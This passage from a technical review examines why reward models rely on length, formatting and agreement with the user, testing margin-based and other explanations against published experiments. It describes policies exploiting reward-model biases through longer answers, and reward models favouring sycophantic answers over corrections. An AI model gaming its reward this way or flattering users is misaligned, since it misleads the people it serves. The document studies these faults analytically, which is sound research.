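where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, μₖ is its centre and V is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 90% and 10% of the data and centres of length 1. At V = 0.25, their weights are 0.78 and 0.29. At V = 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91, so the larger cluster has almost no advantage. In the worked example too, the cue gained a share only because the quality gap varied. This part of the kernel result is really about a predictive cue, since it describes the best squared-loss fit to the whole distribution and doesn't depend on the order of learning.

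Lim and colleagues then ask whether the shortcut survives when training penalizes large margins. They add (λ/2) × output² to the logistic loss, where λ is now the strength of the penalty. As λ becomes very large, the direction of the weights approaches that of the squared-loss solution, which still favours the larger clusters. They trained a two-layer network with each loss on four clusters of points in a plane. The penalty moved only the logistic-loss boundary, which matched the squared-loss boundary at λ = 1.0.

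They conclude that maximum-margin bias is not the only cause of shortcut learning. The test supports that conclusion, but it doesn't rule out a margin effect, because the penalty did move the logistic-loss boundary. In the worked example, a strong penalty keeps margins small, so the small-margin approximation becomes accurate and the weights point in the direction that solves Σθ = (2/β)μ. The cue's share then rises from 22% to 36%, so penalizing margins can increase reliance on a cue that predicts the label.

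Lim and colleagues have less direct evidence from larger networks. In a pretrained ResNet-18, an image classifier, shortcut labels for two photograph datasets aligned better with the kernel's top directions than the true labels did. But the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test images, so some of that alignment is expected.

### Four tests

The three explanations imply different results when a developer changes the data or the training. The predictions in this table are inferred from the theories, not taken from experiments.

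| Change | Margin effect | Predictive cue | Early learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the cue larger in the features | Share rises | No change | Share rises early in training, then fades |
| Add pairs from the same mix | Share falls | No change | No change for the same number of steps |
| Train longer on the same pairs | Share approaches the maximum-margin value | Share settles at the population value | Share falls as quality catches up |
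| Give every pair the same quality gap | Cue can keep its weight | Cue gets no weight | Cue gains weight, then loses its share |

**Rescaling the cue.** With one opposing pair and private features of size 6, tripling the cue from B = 1 to B = 3 raises the maximum-margin share from 47% to 82% but doesn't change the share at the population optimum. With frozen features, a developer can test for a margin effect by estimating the length direction from pairs that differ only in length, multiplying that component by three and retraining the output layer. Training has to run long enough, because gradient descent also learns a larger cue faster at first. The test is less useful for a fully fine-tuned model, which can rescale its own features.

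Suppose one pair in ten opposes the cue, B is 3 and every pair has a private feature of size 6. Adding data then lowers the maximum-margin share from 79% with 10 pairs to 42% with 100 and 7% with 1,000, because the model has more opposing pairs to memorize. Adding data doesn't change the share at the population optimum and only makes the estimate of it more precise. If a larger dataset also means more training steps, the early-learning explanation also predicts a fall, so the number of steps should be the same for every dataset size.

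**Training longer.** This test is the hardest to interpret because repeated passes allow memorization but also give the model more time to learn quality. A better version compares ten passes over 8,000 pairs with one pass over 80,000 pairs from the same source, using the same batch size and learning rate schedule. Both models take the same number of steps, but only the first trains on repeated pairs. If the first model has a larger length gap relative to its quality gap, the cause is something about the finite sample, such as a margin effect, because unfinished learning would affect both models about equally.

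Holding the quality gap constant is the clearest way to tell a margin effect from a predictive cue. In the worked example for the maximum-margin solution, the quality gap was constant and length still supplied 82% of the margin, whereas the population optimum gives length no weight. A developer could approximate a constant gap by planting the same kind of error in every rejected answer. However, the gap has to be constant in the model's own features, and the model will detect some planted errors more easily than others.

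The rate at which a reward model prefers the cue is a poor measure for any of these tests. If two answers are equal except that one uses a list, any positive weight on lists makes the model choose the list every time. A model trained on data with a 65.5% lean toward lists could therefore prefer them in nearly 100% of such pairs without any margin effect. The size of the score gap, compared with the gap for a known difference in quality, is more informative.

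### Which tests exist for reward models

No published experiment on reward models seems to have rescaled a cue or held the quality gap constant. The closest to a rescaling test is by Lim and colleagues, who enlarged a patch in the corner of digit images from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. The shortcut aligned better with the top kernel directions as the patch grew, but alignment measures how easy the cue is to learn, not how much the trained network relies on it.

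In the largest experiment with added data, *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, using votes as labels. Preferences for style, such as longer or richer answers, weakened as the models and datasets grew. The models also got steadily better at rejecting well-written answers that contained errors or missed the question. Wang and colleagues suggest that such weaknesses in reward models may come from too little training data.

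That seems to conflict with the theorem that more data from the same distribution can't remove a cue's weight. But each model saw its pairs only once, in batches of 10,000, so more data also meant more steps, up to about 1,500. The weight on quality may have had more time to catch up with the weight on style. Since there was only one pass, memorization across passes can't explain the smaller runs' bias. The votes themselves may also have favoured style only weakly, in which case the population optimum would have a weak style preference.

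*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* reports the opposite pattern on artificial data designed to contain a predictive cue. In linear models trained on 200 to 50,000 pairs, accuracy on ordinary test pairs rose with more data, but accuracy on pairs with the cue reversed levelled off just below 50%. A small neural network levelled off at about 25%. A predictive cue should produce this pattern. Adding randomly labelled ties to the training data reduced reliance on the cue.

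In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, held-out accuracy falls with longer training. A margin effect could explain this, but so could memorization unrelated to length or formatting. Measuring the length gap after each pass through the training data would be more useful than held-out accuracy for telling the two apart.

A different kind of test removes the cue's average advantage. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, balanced three preference datasets so that the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter, by similar amounts. The correlation between reward and length within a batch changed as follows:

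| Dataset | Original pairs | Length-balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (web questions) | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack (technical questions) | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD (dialogue) | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The first two results show that the imbalance in the data mattered, but all three explanations predict this. The RLCD result doesn't necessarily mean the model still put weight on length, because a score can correlate with length if longer answers in the batch are better in other ways.

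Longer chatbot answers after reinforcement learning are even weaker evidence of a margin effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which answers also grew longer when the reward came from a rubric, a checklist of things an answer should contain. That work used no preference-trained reward model, so drift towards a maximum-margin solution could not have caused the growth. Most of the rubric's weight was on including things, and longer answers tend to include more.

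Some datasets can't be used to tell the explanations apart. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines DPO data in which one language model supplies the chosen answers and another the rejected ones. On school mathematics problems, a logistic regression tried to tell chosen answers from rejected ones using only style features such as bold text and hash marks, excluding length. It scored 83% on one dataset and 100%, a perfect ranking, on another, where guessing would score 50%. When style alone always identifies the chosen answer, it is predictive, easy to learn early and free of opposing examples. A reward model trained on such data would probably rely on formatting whichever explanation is correct, so tests of the margin theory need data with a substantial number of opposing pairs.

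## Measuring reliance on length and formatting

Every test for a margin effect needs a measure of how much a reward model relies on the cue. Researchers mainly use the correlation between score and length, the accuracy on opposing pairs, and the change in score after an edit that alters only the cue. These measures can give conflicting results for the same model. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest open reward models. Its scores rose with length on a general benchmark (rank correlation 0.27). But when they lengthened correct solutions to school mathematics problems, the model scored them above wrong solutions less often.

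### Correlation between score and length

Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and correlated the answers' scores with their lengths. They also counted how often the longer answer in a training pair was the preferred one.

| Dataset | Longer answer chosen | Correlation of score and length | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 61.5% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 70% |
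| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 80% |

The two columns measure different things. A reward model that learned only that longer answers win 55.7% of the time would give the longer answer a lead of log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23, which matches the data exactly. Its correlation with length could still be close to 1, because nothing else would affect the score. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites the two columns as evidence that reward models amplify a mild imbalance into a strong correlation, but a model could show that correlation without amplifying the imbalance.

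A high correlation may therefore mean that the model has learned little about quality, rather than that it puts a large weight on length. That would explain why WebGPT has the weakest imbalance but the strongest correlation, since its reward model was also the least accurate. Balancing the WebGPT pairs by length almost eliminated the correlation, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack, the balanced model still reached 61.9%, which is better evidence that a reward model can learn something other than length.

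Correlations across different prompts are even harder to interpret, because scores for different prompts have no common zero point. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and score over 5,000 prompts with five answers each, and concludes that length is not the dominant factor. A more useful figure is the share of prompts for which the longest answer scored highest, which was 30.8%, compared with 20% expected by chance. Fein and colleagues calculated the correlation separately within each of 512 prompts, using 64 answers per prompt. Its average size across five reward models was only 0.10.

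Length is also hard to separate from formatting, because answers with lists tend to be longer. Wang and colleagues estimated how much weight each of 74,508 training pairs should get to make a reward model less dependent on style. Pairs whose chosen answer had more bullet points got slightly less weight, with a correlation of −0.073. Among the 17,029 pairs whose two answers were nearly equal in length, the correlation was 0.005, so the apparent correction for lists was mostly a correction for length.

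### How much of the reward gain came from length

In their best-known measurement, Singhal and colleagues trained language models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared the reward of the answers before and after training. Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

To see how much of the gain came from longer answers, they grouped the answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured the gain within each group.

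| Dataset | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The share that did not come from length may be higher on Stack because answers there were already near the length limit. On WebGPT and Stack, the answers from before and after training overlapped little in length, so few length groups contained enough of each. A second set of runs used a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together. In those runs, this share was 15.1% for WebGPT, 56.5% for Stack and 19.1% for RLCD.

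Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. Any preference the judges had for long answers can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

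These results show what reinforcement learning exploited, not how much weight the reward model put on length. A language model can add words more easily than it can correct its facts, so even a modest weight on length could account for most of the gain. In all three datasets, the chosen answer was more often the longer one, so the fact that length predicted the preferred answer would be enough to explain the result.

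Another experiment in the same paper bears more directly on the margin theory. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for several passes and averaged each training pair's margin over every pass except the first. Most averages were near zero. The chosen answer was usually the longer one in pairs with strongly positive averages and the shorter one in pairs with strongly negative averages.

Near the maximum-margin limit, every training pair would have a positive margin, including the pairs that oppose the length cue. These models still confidently misranked many of those pairs, on average from the second pass on. The length bias was therefore present before the models had memorized the exceptions, as the predictive-cue and early-learning explanations predict.

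### Accuracy when style favours the wrong answer

Accuracy on opposing pairs shows directly whether a cue can outweigh quality. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code, each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model rewrote the answers so that each came in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The benchmark pairs the right and wrong answers to each prompt in all nine combinations of styles.

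The comparisons fall into three groups. In Easy pairs the right answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal pairs the styles match, and in Hard pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Of the nearly 40 reward models tested, the one with the best average accuracy did slightly worse than chance on the Hard pairs.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (best average) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
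| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

SOLAR has the highest Hard accuracy among the top 20 models, but also the lowest Easy accuracy. Its high Hard score reflects a bias toward plainer answers rather than resistance to style.

Hard accuracy also depends on how well the model distinguishes correct responses from incorrect ones. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. The length effect is only 0.19, but it ranks the wrong answer first because the quality gap is just 0.01.

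A simple model can separate the effects of correctness and style. Suppose the part of the score gap that comes from correctness is normally distributed, and a more elaborate style adds a fixed amount to a response's score. The accuracies then determine the average effect of correctness and the effect of style, both measured in standard deviations of the correctness part. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the two effects are roughly equal, at about 0.57 for correctness and 0.66 for style.

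Wang and colleagues also trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on the Skywork pairs. Its Hard accuracy was almost the same for general knowledge (29.9%) as for code (29.1%), but the same calculation shows that the reasons differed. For general knowledge, style was worth about 0.92 and correctness 0.39. For code, style was worth only about 0.58, but correctness was worth 0.03. The model barely distinguished working code from broken code, with a Normal accuracy of 52.2%, so even a weaker preference for style decided most comparisons.

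In tests of the margin theory, a rise in Hard accuracy after a change in training may mean that the model put less weight on style or that it became better at spotting errors. RM-Bench also compares models trained on many different datasets, so by itself it can't show whether any of them exaggerated a cue beyond its rate in the training pairs.

A different problem with general benchmarks is that style may help identify the right answer. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict its labels. In the benchmark's Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest features were structural, dominated by length and formatting in the rejected answers. A reward model would gain accuracy there just by penalizing long answers. Unchanged accuracy on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a correction for length did no harm.

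### Edits that change only the cue

When one answer in a pair is an edited copy of the other, the two differ in little besides the edited feature. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made 200 such pairs for each kind of formatting by taking answers that contained it and removing only that formatting. A reward model unaffected by formatting should prefer each version about half the time.

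| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |

Zhang and colleagues found that FsfairX favoured bold type and lists but not emojis, consistent with the imbalances in its training data. OffsetBias is the same model after further training on data designed to remove several other biases. Its preference for bold type weakened, but its preference for lists grew from 68.5% to 84%.

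Win rates measure how consistently a model prefers a cue, but not how strongly. *DynaCF* (2026) edits the chosen answer to neutralize its style, then records how much the margin changes and whether the preference flips. The size of the change is the better measure of the cue's weight, because a flip also depends on the quality gap between the answers. But *DynaCF* ignores the sign of the change, so it can't distinguish a model that penalizes lists from one that rewards them.

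A program can strip out bold type without changing the words, but changing an answer's length requires rewriting it. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how much a rewrite can distort the result. They added spelling errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, so beginning with a vowel seemed to lower the score by two points.

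Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the review a second time, so that it begins with a vowel again, and comparing the two rewrites. The second rewrite also scored −5.6 because both rewrites had correct spelling, so the apparent effect disappeared. As they increased the number of errors, the estimate from single rewrites became increasingly wrong, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

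The method works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the cue. These assumptions are plausible for spelling but less so for length, because a model may add facts when asked to lengthen an answer and drop them when asked to shorten one.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models and estimated a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers had suggested. They conclude that "length bias" in those models may be mainly an artifact of the simpler method. Neither the margin theory nor its rivals need to explain any part of the effect that is an artifact.

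### How few biased pairs are enough

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data it takes to create a formatting bias. They removed the UltraFeedback pairs that contained the formatting being tested, then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B for one pass over each mixture.

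| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The starting set had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is about 500 pairs or fewer. With 128 pairs in a batch, each training step included less than one biased pair on average.

In every training pair where only one answer had the added formatting, that answer won. Even a model with unlimited data from this mixture would therefore learn to prefer the formatting every time. The observed preferences were below that level, so they are not evidence that the model amplified a small imbalance into a large bias. Training made only one pass over the data, so memorization across passes can't have contributed.

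The experiment shows that a cue's overall frequency is a poor guide to its influence. A developer who finds bold type in 1% of the pairs should check how often the bolded answer is preferred when the other has no bold type. The preference rose gradually as Zhang and colleagues added more biased pairs, which suggests that the effect had not reached its limit after one pass through the training data.

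The reward model scored answers with bold type higher 57.5% of the time, even though its training pairs contained no bold type. With only 200 test pairs, that could be chance. It could also come from the underlying language model, which had learned to associate bold type with polished answers before the preference training.

Zhang and colleagues used reward models with added bias to train language models. Both PPO and DPO with fresh answers at each round produced more bold type and lists than DPO on a fixed set of answers. As with length, this is better evidence of how easy the reward was to exploit than of how the reward model acquired its bias.

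### Rates in the training data and in model preferences

The closest comparison between training data and learned preferences comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues. They tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork pairs, with 100 questions per cue. They made each pair of answers with the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference.

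In the training data, when only one answer had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. On the edited pairs, the reward models preferred the list 89.5% of the time. The human judges chose the list about as often as the models did, so this increase doesn't show that the models exaggerated the preference. Lists also had the lowest rate of disagreement between models and people, at roughly 15%. When two answers differ only in whether they use a list, even a mild preference for lists can decide nearly every comparison, for people as well as models.

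The result for length was weaker. The reward models scored the padded answer higher 60.1% of the time, which is about how often the longer answer was preferred in the datasets of Singhal and colleagues. A model with a strong positive weight on length would have scored almost every padded answer higher.

The study's strongest evidence of exaggeration involves jargon. When only one answer in a training pair used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, yet on the edited pairs the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Across all five cues, the average correlation between cue and preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that training magnifies small imbalances. These averages include jargon and vagueness, where the models did worst, so they overstate the problem for lists.

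The pattern that most favours the margin theory is a reward model exaggerating a preference beyond what its training data shows, because the population optimum should match the data as well as the model can. To detect this, a developer needs score gaps, not win rates. If lists win 65.5% of the time and are unrelated to quality, the population optimum scores an answer with a list log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, higher than one without. Only a gap clearly larger than that would be an exaggeration.

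Even a much larger lead could have causes other than a margin effect. Repeated passes can inflate all the score gaps, so the developer should also check whether the gap for a known difference in quality has grown by the same factor. Training may have stopped while the model still relied on an easy cue. The language model may have favoured lists before preference training started. Or lists may partly stand in for a quality that the model measures badly, such as clear organization, in which case 0.64 is the wrong baseline. Comparing training on repeated pairs with training on fresh ones would help separate a margin effect from these other causes.

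### Biases in strong recent reward models

Length still affects the scores that newer reward models give. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork V2 family and an older one based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. For each mathematics problem, they compared a wrong solution (184 words on average) with a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A model unaffected by length would score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one was padded.

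All five models failed this test, but in different directions. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance with the shorter correct solutions and much better with the padded ones. Several newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected the bias.

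The reversal shows that the direction of a length bias can depend on the data. It doesn't identify the mechanism, because any mechanism that gives a positive weight to a cue that predicts success can also give a negative weight to a cue that predicts rejection. The test also doesn't show whether the models exaggerated the imbalance, since that would require knowing how often the shorter answer won in each training set.

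To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues take the average hidden state of the padded solutions and subtract the average for the shorter correct ones. Scaled to a length of one, this difference gives a direction p, which they call a probe. They then remove that direction from every hidden state h before the output layer computes the score:

corrected h = h − (p · h)p.

For a linear output layer with weights w, this is the same as changing the weights and leaving the hidden states alone, because

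w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h.

The average score gap between padded and shorter solutions therefore becomes exactly zero on the examples used to build the probe, so testing the correction requires other data.

The correction worked to a useful extent. On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model. For the Skywork model that penalized padding, it rose from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected if the correction removes a penalty. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the average within-prompt correlation fell in magnitude from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

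For general prompts, Fein and colleagues built new probes from answers to similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics. They caution that how well the correction works depends on the reward model and the examples used to build the probe. Smaller models may represent the same bias along several directions, so removing one direction would leave some of the bias.

The probe could also help test the margin theory. The distance between the two average hidden states estimates B, the size of the length cue in the model's own features, and w · p is the weight the model puts on that cue. If the features are frozen, a developer could compute the maximum-margin solution for the same training pairs and compare its weight along p with the trained model's. The best logistic fit to a much larger sample would give the weight expected if the model uses length as a predictive cue.

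Fein and colleagues also found that reward models' scores were weakly correlated with how typical an answer was of particular language models. The correlation was about 0.1 on average and between 0.2 and 0.4 in magnitude for some. This bias could affect any measurement based on edits. If a language model writes the longer version of an answer, the score may change because the text now sounds like that model. Comparing two rewritten versions, as Reber and colleagues do, should reduce this problem.

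### When length carries information

One objection to all these measurements is that longer answers often deserve higher scores, because they can include steps, examples or warnings that shorter answers leave out. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates an answer's quality into "desirability" and "information mass", roughly how suitable the answer is and how much it tells the reader. On that view, a judge may score a long answer higher because of its information rather than its length.

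Attempts to remove the length effect support part of the objection. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues, which examined two methods that reduced the correlation between reward and length. Both methods also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Zero correlation with length is therefore the wrong target for a reward model.

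The objection also applies to RM-Bench. In its general-knowledge pairs, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones more than 400. Someone who wanted a full explanation might reasonably prefer the longer answer despite its one factual error, but the benchmark counts that preference as a mistake. The objection is weaker for mathematics, where even the concise answers average about 320 tokens and a wrong result is hard to excuse.

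Fein and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty with a narrower standard. Length may affect a reward model's scores, but extra words should not change how the model ranks a correct solution against a wrong one. Bharadwaj and colleagues use human judgement as the standard, which also works for questions without a single correct answer. However, with 100 pairs per cue, their estimates can easily be off by several percentage points.

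The answer to the objection determines how much bias there is for the margin theory to explain. If length stands in for information that the model's other features measure badly, it would keep some weight even at the population optimum. A developer can check by making two longer versions of each answer, one with padding and one with relevant detail, and having people judge both. A reward model that rewards information should raise its score only for the added detail. If padding raises the score equally, the model is responding to length itself, and it makes sense to ask whether the weight on length is larger than the training data can explain.

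## Measuring reliance on agreement with the user

Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the user's opinion. For example, "Modern art takes as much skill as classical painting" agrees with someone who admires modern art but contradicts someone who calls it lazy. To measure how much a reward model relies on agreement, researchers therefore need prompts in which the user's opinion is known.

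### Why agreement is a harder case than length

Let u be the user's view on a question and a the view in the answer, each either +1 or −1. The answer agrees with the user when ua = 1. Suppose the hidden state has one entry for u and one for a. Subtracting the hidden state for a disagreeing answer from that for an agreeing one gives (0, 2u). If users are evenly split, the second entry is positive in half the pairs and negative in the other half, so no fixed weight on it rewards agreement. A linear output layer can reward agreement only if earlier layers compute the product ua, or something close to it.

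In the XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, the true rule had this product form and the shortcut was a single entry, which the network learned first. Agreement is a more complicated shortcut, so a network trained from scratch would probably learn it late, but a pretrained language model may already represent it.

Even then, agreement about politics may not look like agreement about poetry. Suppose the training pairs cover T topics and agreement has size B in each. Suppose also that the agreement directions for any two topics have a cosine similarity of ρ, because they share one common component and are otherwise unrelated. With no opposing pairs, the cue's share of the margin was 1/(1 + 1/B²). That formula still applies if B² is replaced by

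B² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/T).

For B = 3 and 100 topics, the share is 90% if the directions are identical, 50% if ρ is 0.1 and 8% if ρ is zero. When ρ is zero, the model has a separate weight for each topic, and none of these weights affects its scores on a new topic.

There is some evidence that reward models have a shared direction. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the activations of UltraRM, an open 13-billion-parameter reward model, to tell sycophantic answers from non-sycophantic ones. The probe also worked on political questions that were not in its training data. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) applies similar probes to the layers and attention heads of language models.

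A probe's accuracy doesn't measure B, however, because a probe can separate two kinds of answer perfectly even when the difference between their activations is tiny. For open-ended answers, Papadatos and Freedman also averaged the activations over all tokens, whereas the output layer normally uses only the last token's activation. To estimate B and ρ, a developer could write pairs of answers on several topics, with the answers in each pair differing only in whether they agree with the user. The developer could then compute the average difference in last-token activations for each topic and compare the lengths and directions of the resulting vectors.

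### What the labels reward

Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user. If so, the bias comes from the labels, and a reward model that reproduces it is not evidence of a margin effect.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the classic study of the human preference labels. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They coded each feature as +1, 0 or −1 and used a Bayesian logistic regression to predict the human label from the features. The regression predicted the label correctly for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

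Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer was preferred, though authoritativeness was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because the regression's prior pulls all weights towards zero.

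This regression has more than 600 pairs per feature and misclassifies over a quarter of the pairs, so its weights can't be converging to a maximum-margin solution. They estimate how strongly the labels favour each feature, and any margin effect would have to exceed that baseline.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit of three datasets. An AI grader rated each answer on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries. The last column is calculated from the others and treats agreement as a yes-or-no cue.

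| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | Log-odds without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 0.10 |

If agreement were unrelated to quality, the population optimum would score agreeable answers higher by the log-odds. All three values are well below the 0.64 for lists in the Skywork sample.

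Agreeing with the user is often right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also sorted the claims by validity. When the user made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in every dataset, by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the labels still favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but slightly disfavored it in Community Alignment, by 2.3 points.

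A reward model trained on Community Alignment could still be sycophantic. If its hidden state represents agreement but not whether the claim deserves it, the output layer has to give agreement the same weight for valid and invalid claims. Valid claims could make that weight positive, and the model would then reward agreement with invalid claims even though its raters didn't want that. Margin maximization wouldn't be the cause of this departure from the labels, and unlimited data wouldn't fix it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention this possibility but did not train reward models on the labels.

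In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive when biased labels produce a biased score. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they take the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one and average them over all such pairs. If the raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the population-optimal reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones exactly when the mean log-odds is positive.

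The average log-odds of preferring agreement can be negative even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. The nine pairs contribute log-odds of 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.6, so the average is about −0.1 and the population optimum favours correction on average.

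Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data, so none of the bias in their theory comes from the margin. They also conjecture that labellers favour agreement more when judging answers to their own prompts, because they may believe the mistakes in those prompts. If so, changing the labellers should change the bias, whereas a bias caused only by the margin could persist.

### Comparing reward models with raters

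Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. This is a serious fault, but nobody collected human preferences on the same answers, so we can't tell whether the reward models copied a bias in their labels or exaggerated it.

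Sharma and colleagues came closer by using 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that pi can be written as a fraction. They tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. The reward model was trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. It scored the sycophantic answer higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the correction usually scored higher, but the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

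The 95% figure is weak evidence of reliance on agreement. The sycophantic answers were persuasive and detailed, while the plain corrections gave no details, so a preference for longer or more informative text would produce much the same result. Sharma and colleagues had also picked each sycophantic answer because another reward model scored it highest out of 4,096, so the corrections were compared with unusually strong answers.

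Five crowd-workers without internet access compared each sycophantic answer with the correction that came with an explanation. They were not the user who held the mistaken belief, but they too preferred the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. So at least part of the problem is that people can't always judge which answer is true, and more labels of the same kind would contain the same mistakes.

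Another result from Sharma and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a theory that assumes fixed features. They preceded the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for a truthful answer and the assistant promises one. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic answers. Since its weights were the same, the added exchange must have changed the hidden states. The amount that agreement adds to the score evidently depends on the rest of the prompt, so a B measured on one kind of prompt may not hold for another.

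The direct comparison by Bharadwaj and colleagues does not support the idea that reward models exaggerate how often people prefer sycophantic answers. Human judges preferred the sycophantic version of an answer about 50% of the time, and the four reward models trained on the Skywork pairs did so slightly less often. The models still disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of pairs, which is not far below the 50% expected from two unrelated judges who each choose the sycophantic answer half the time.

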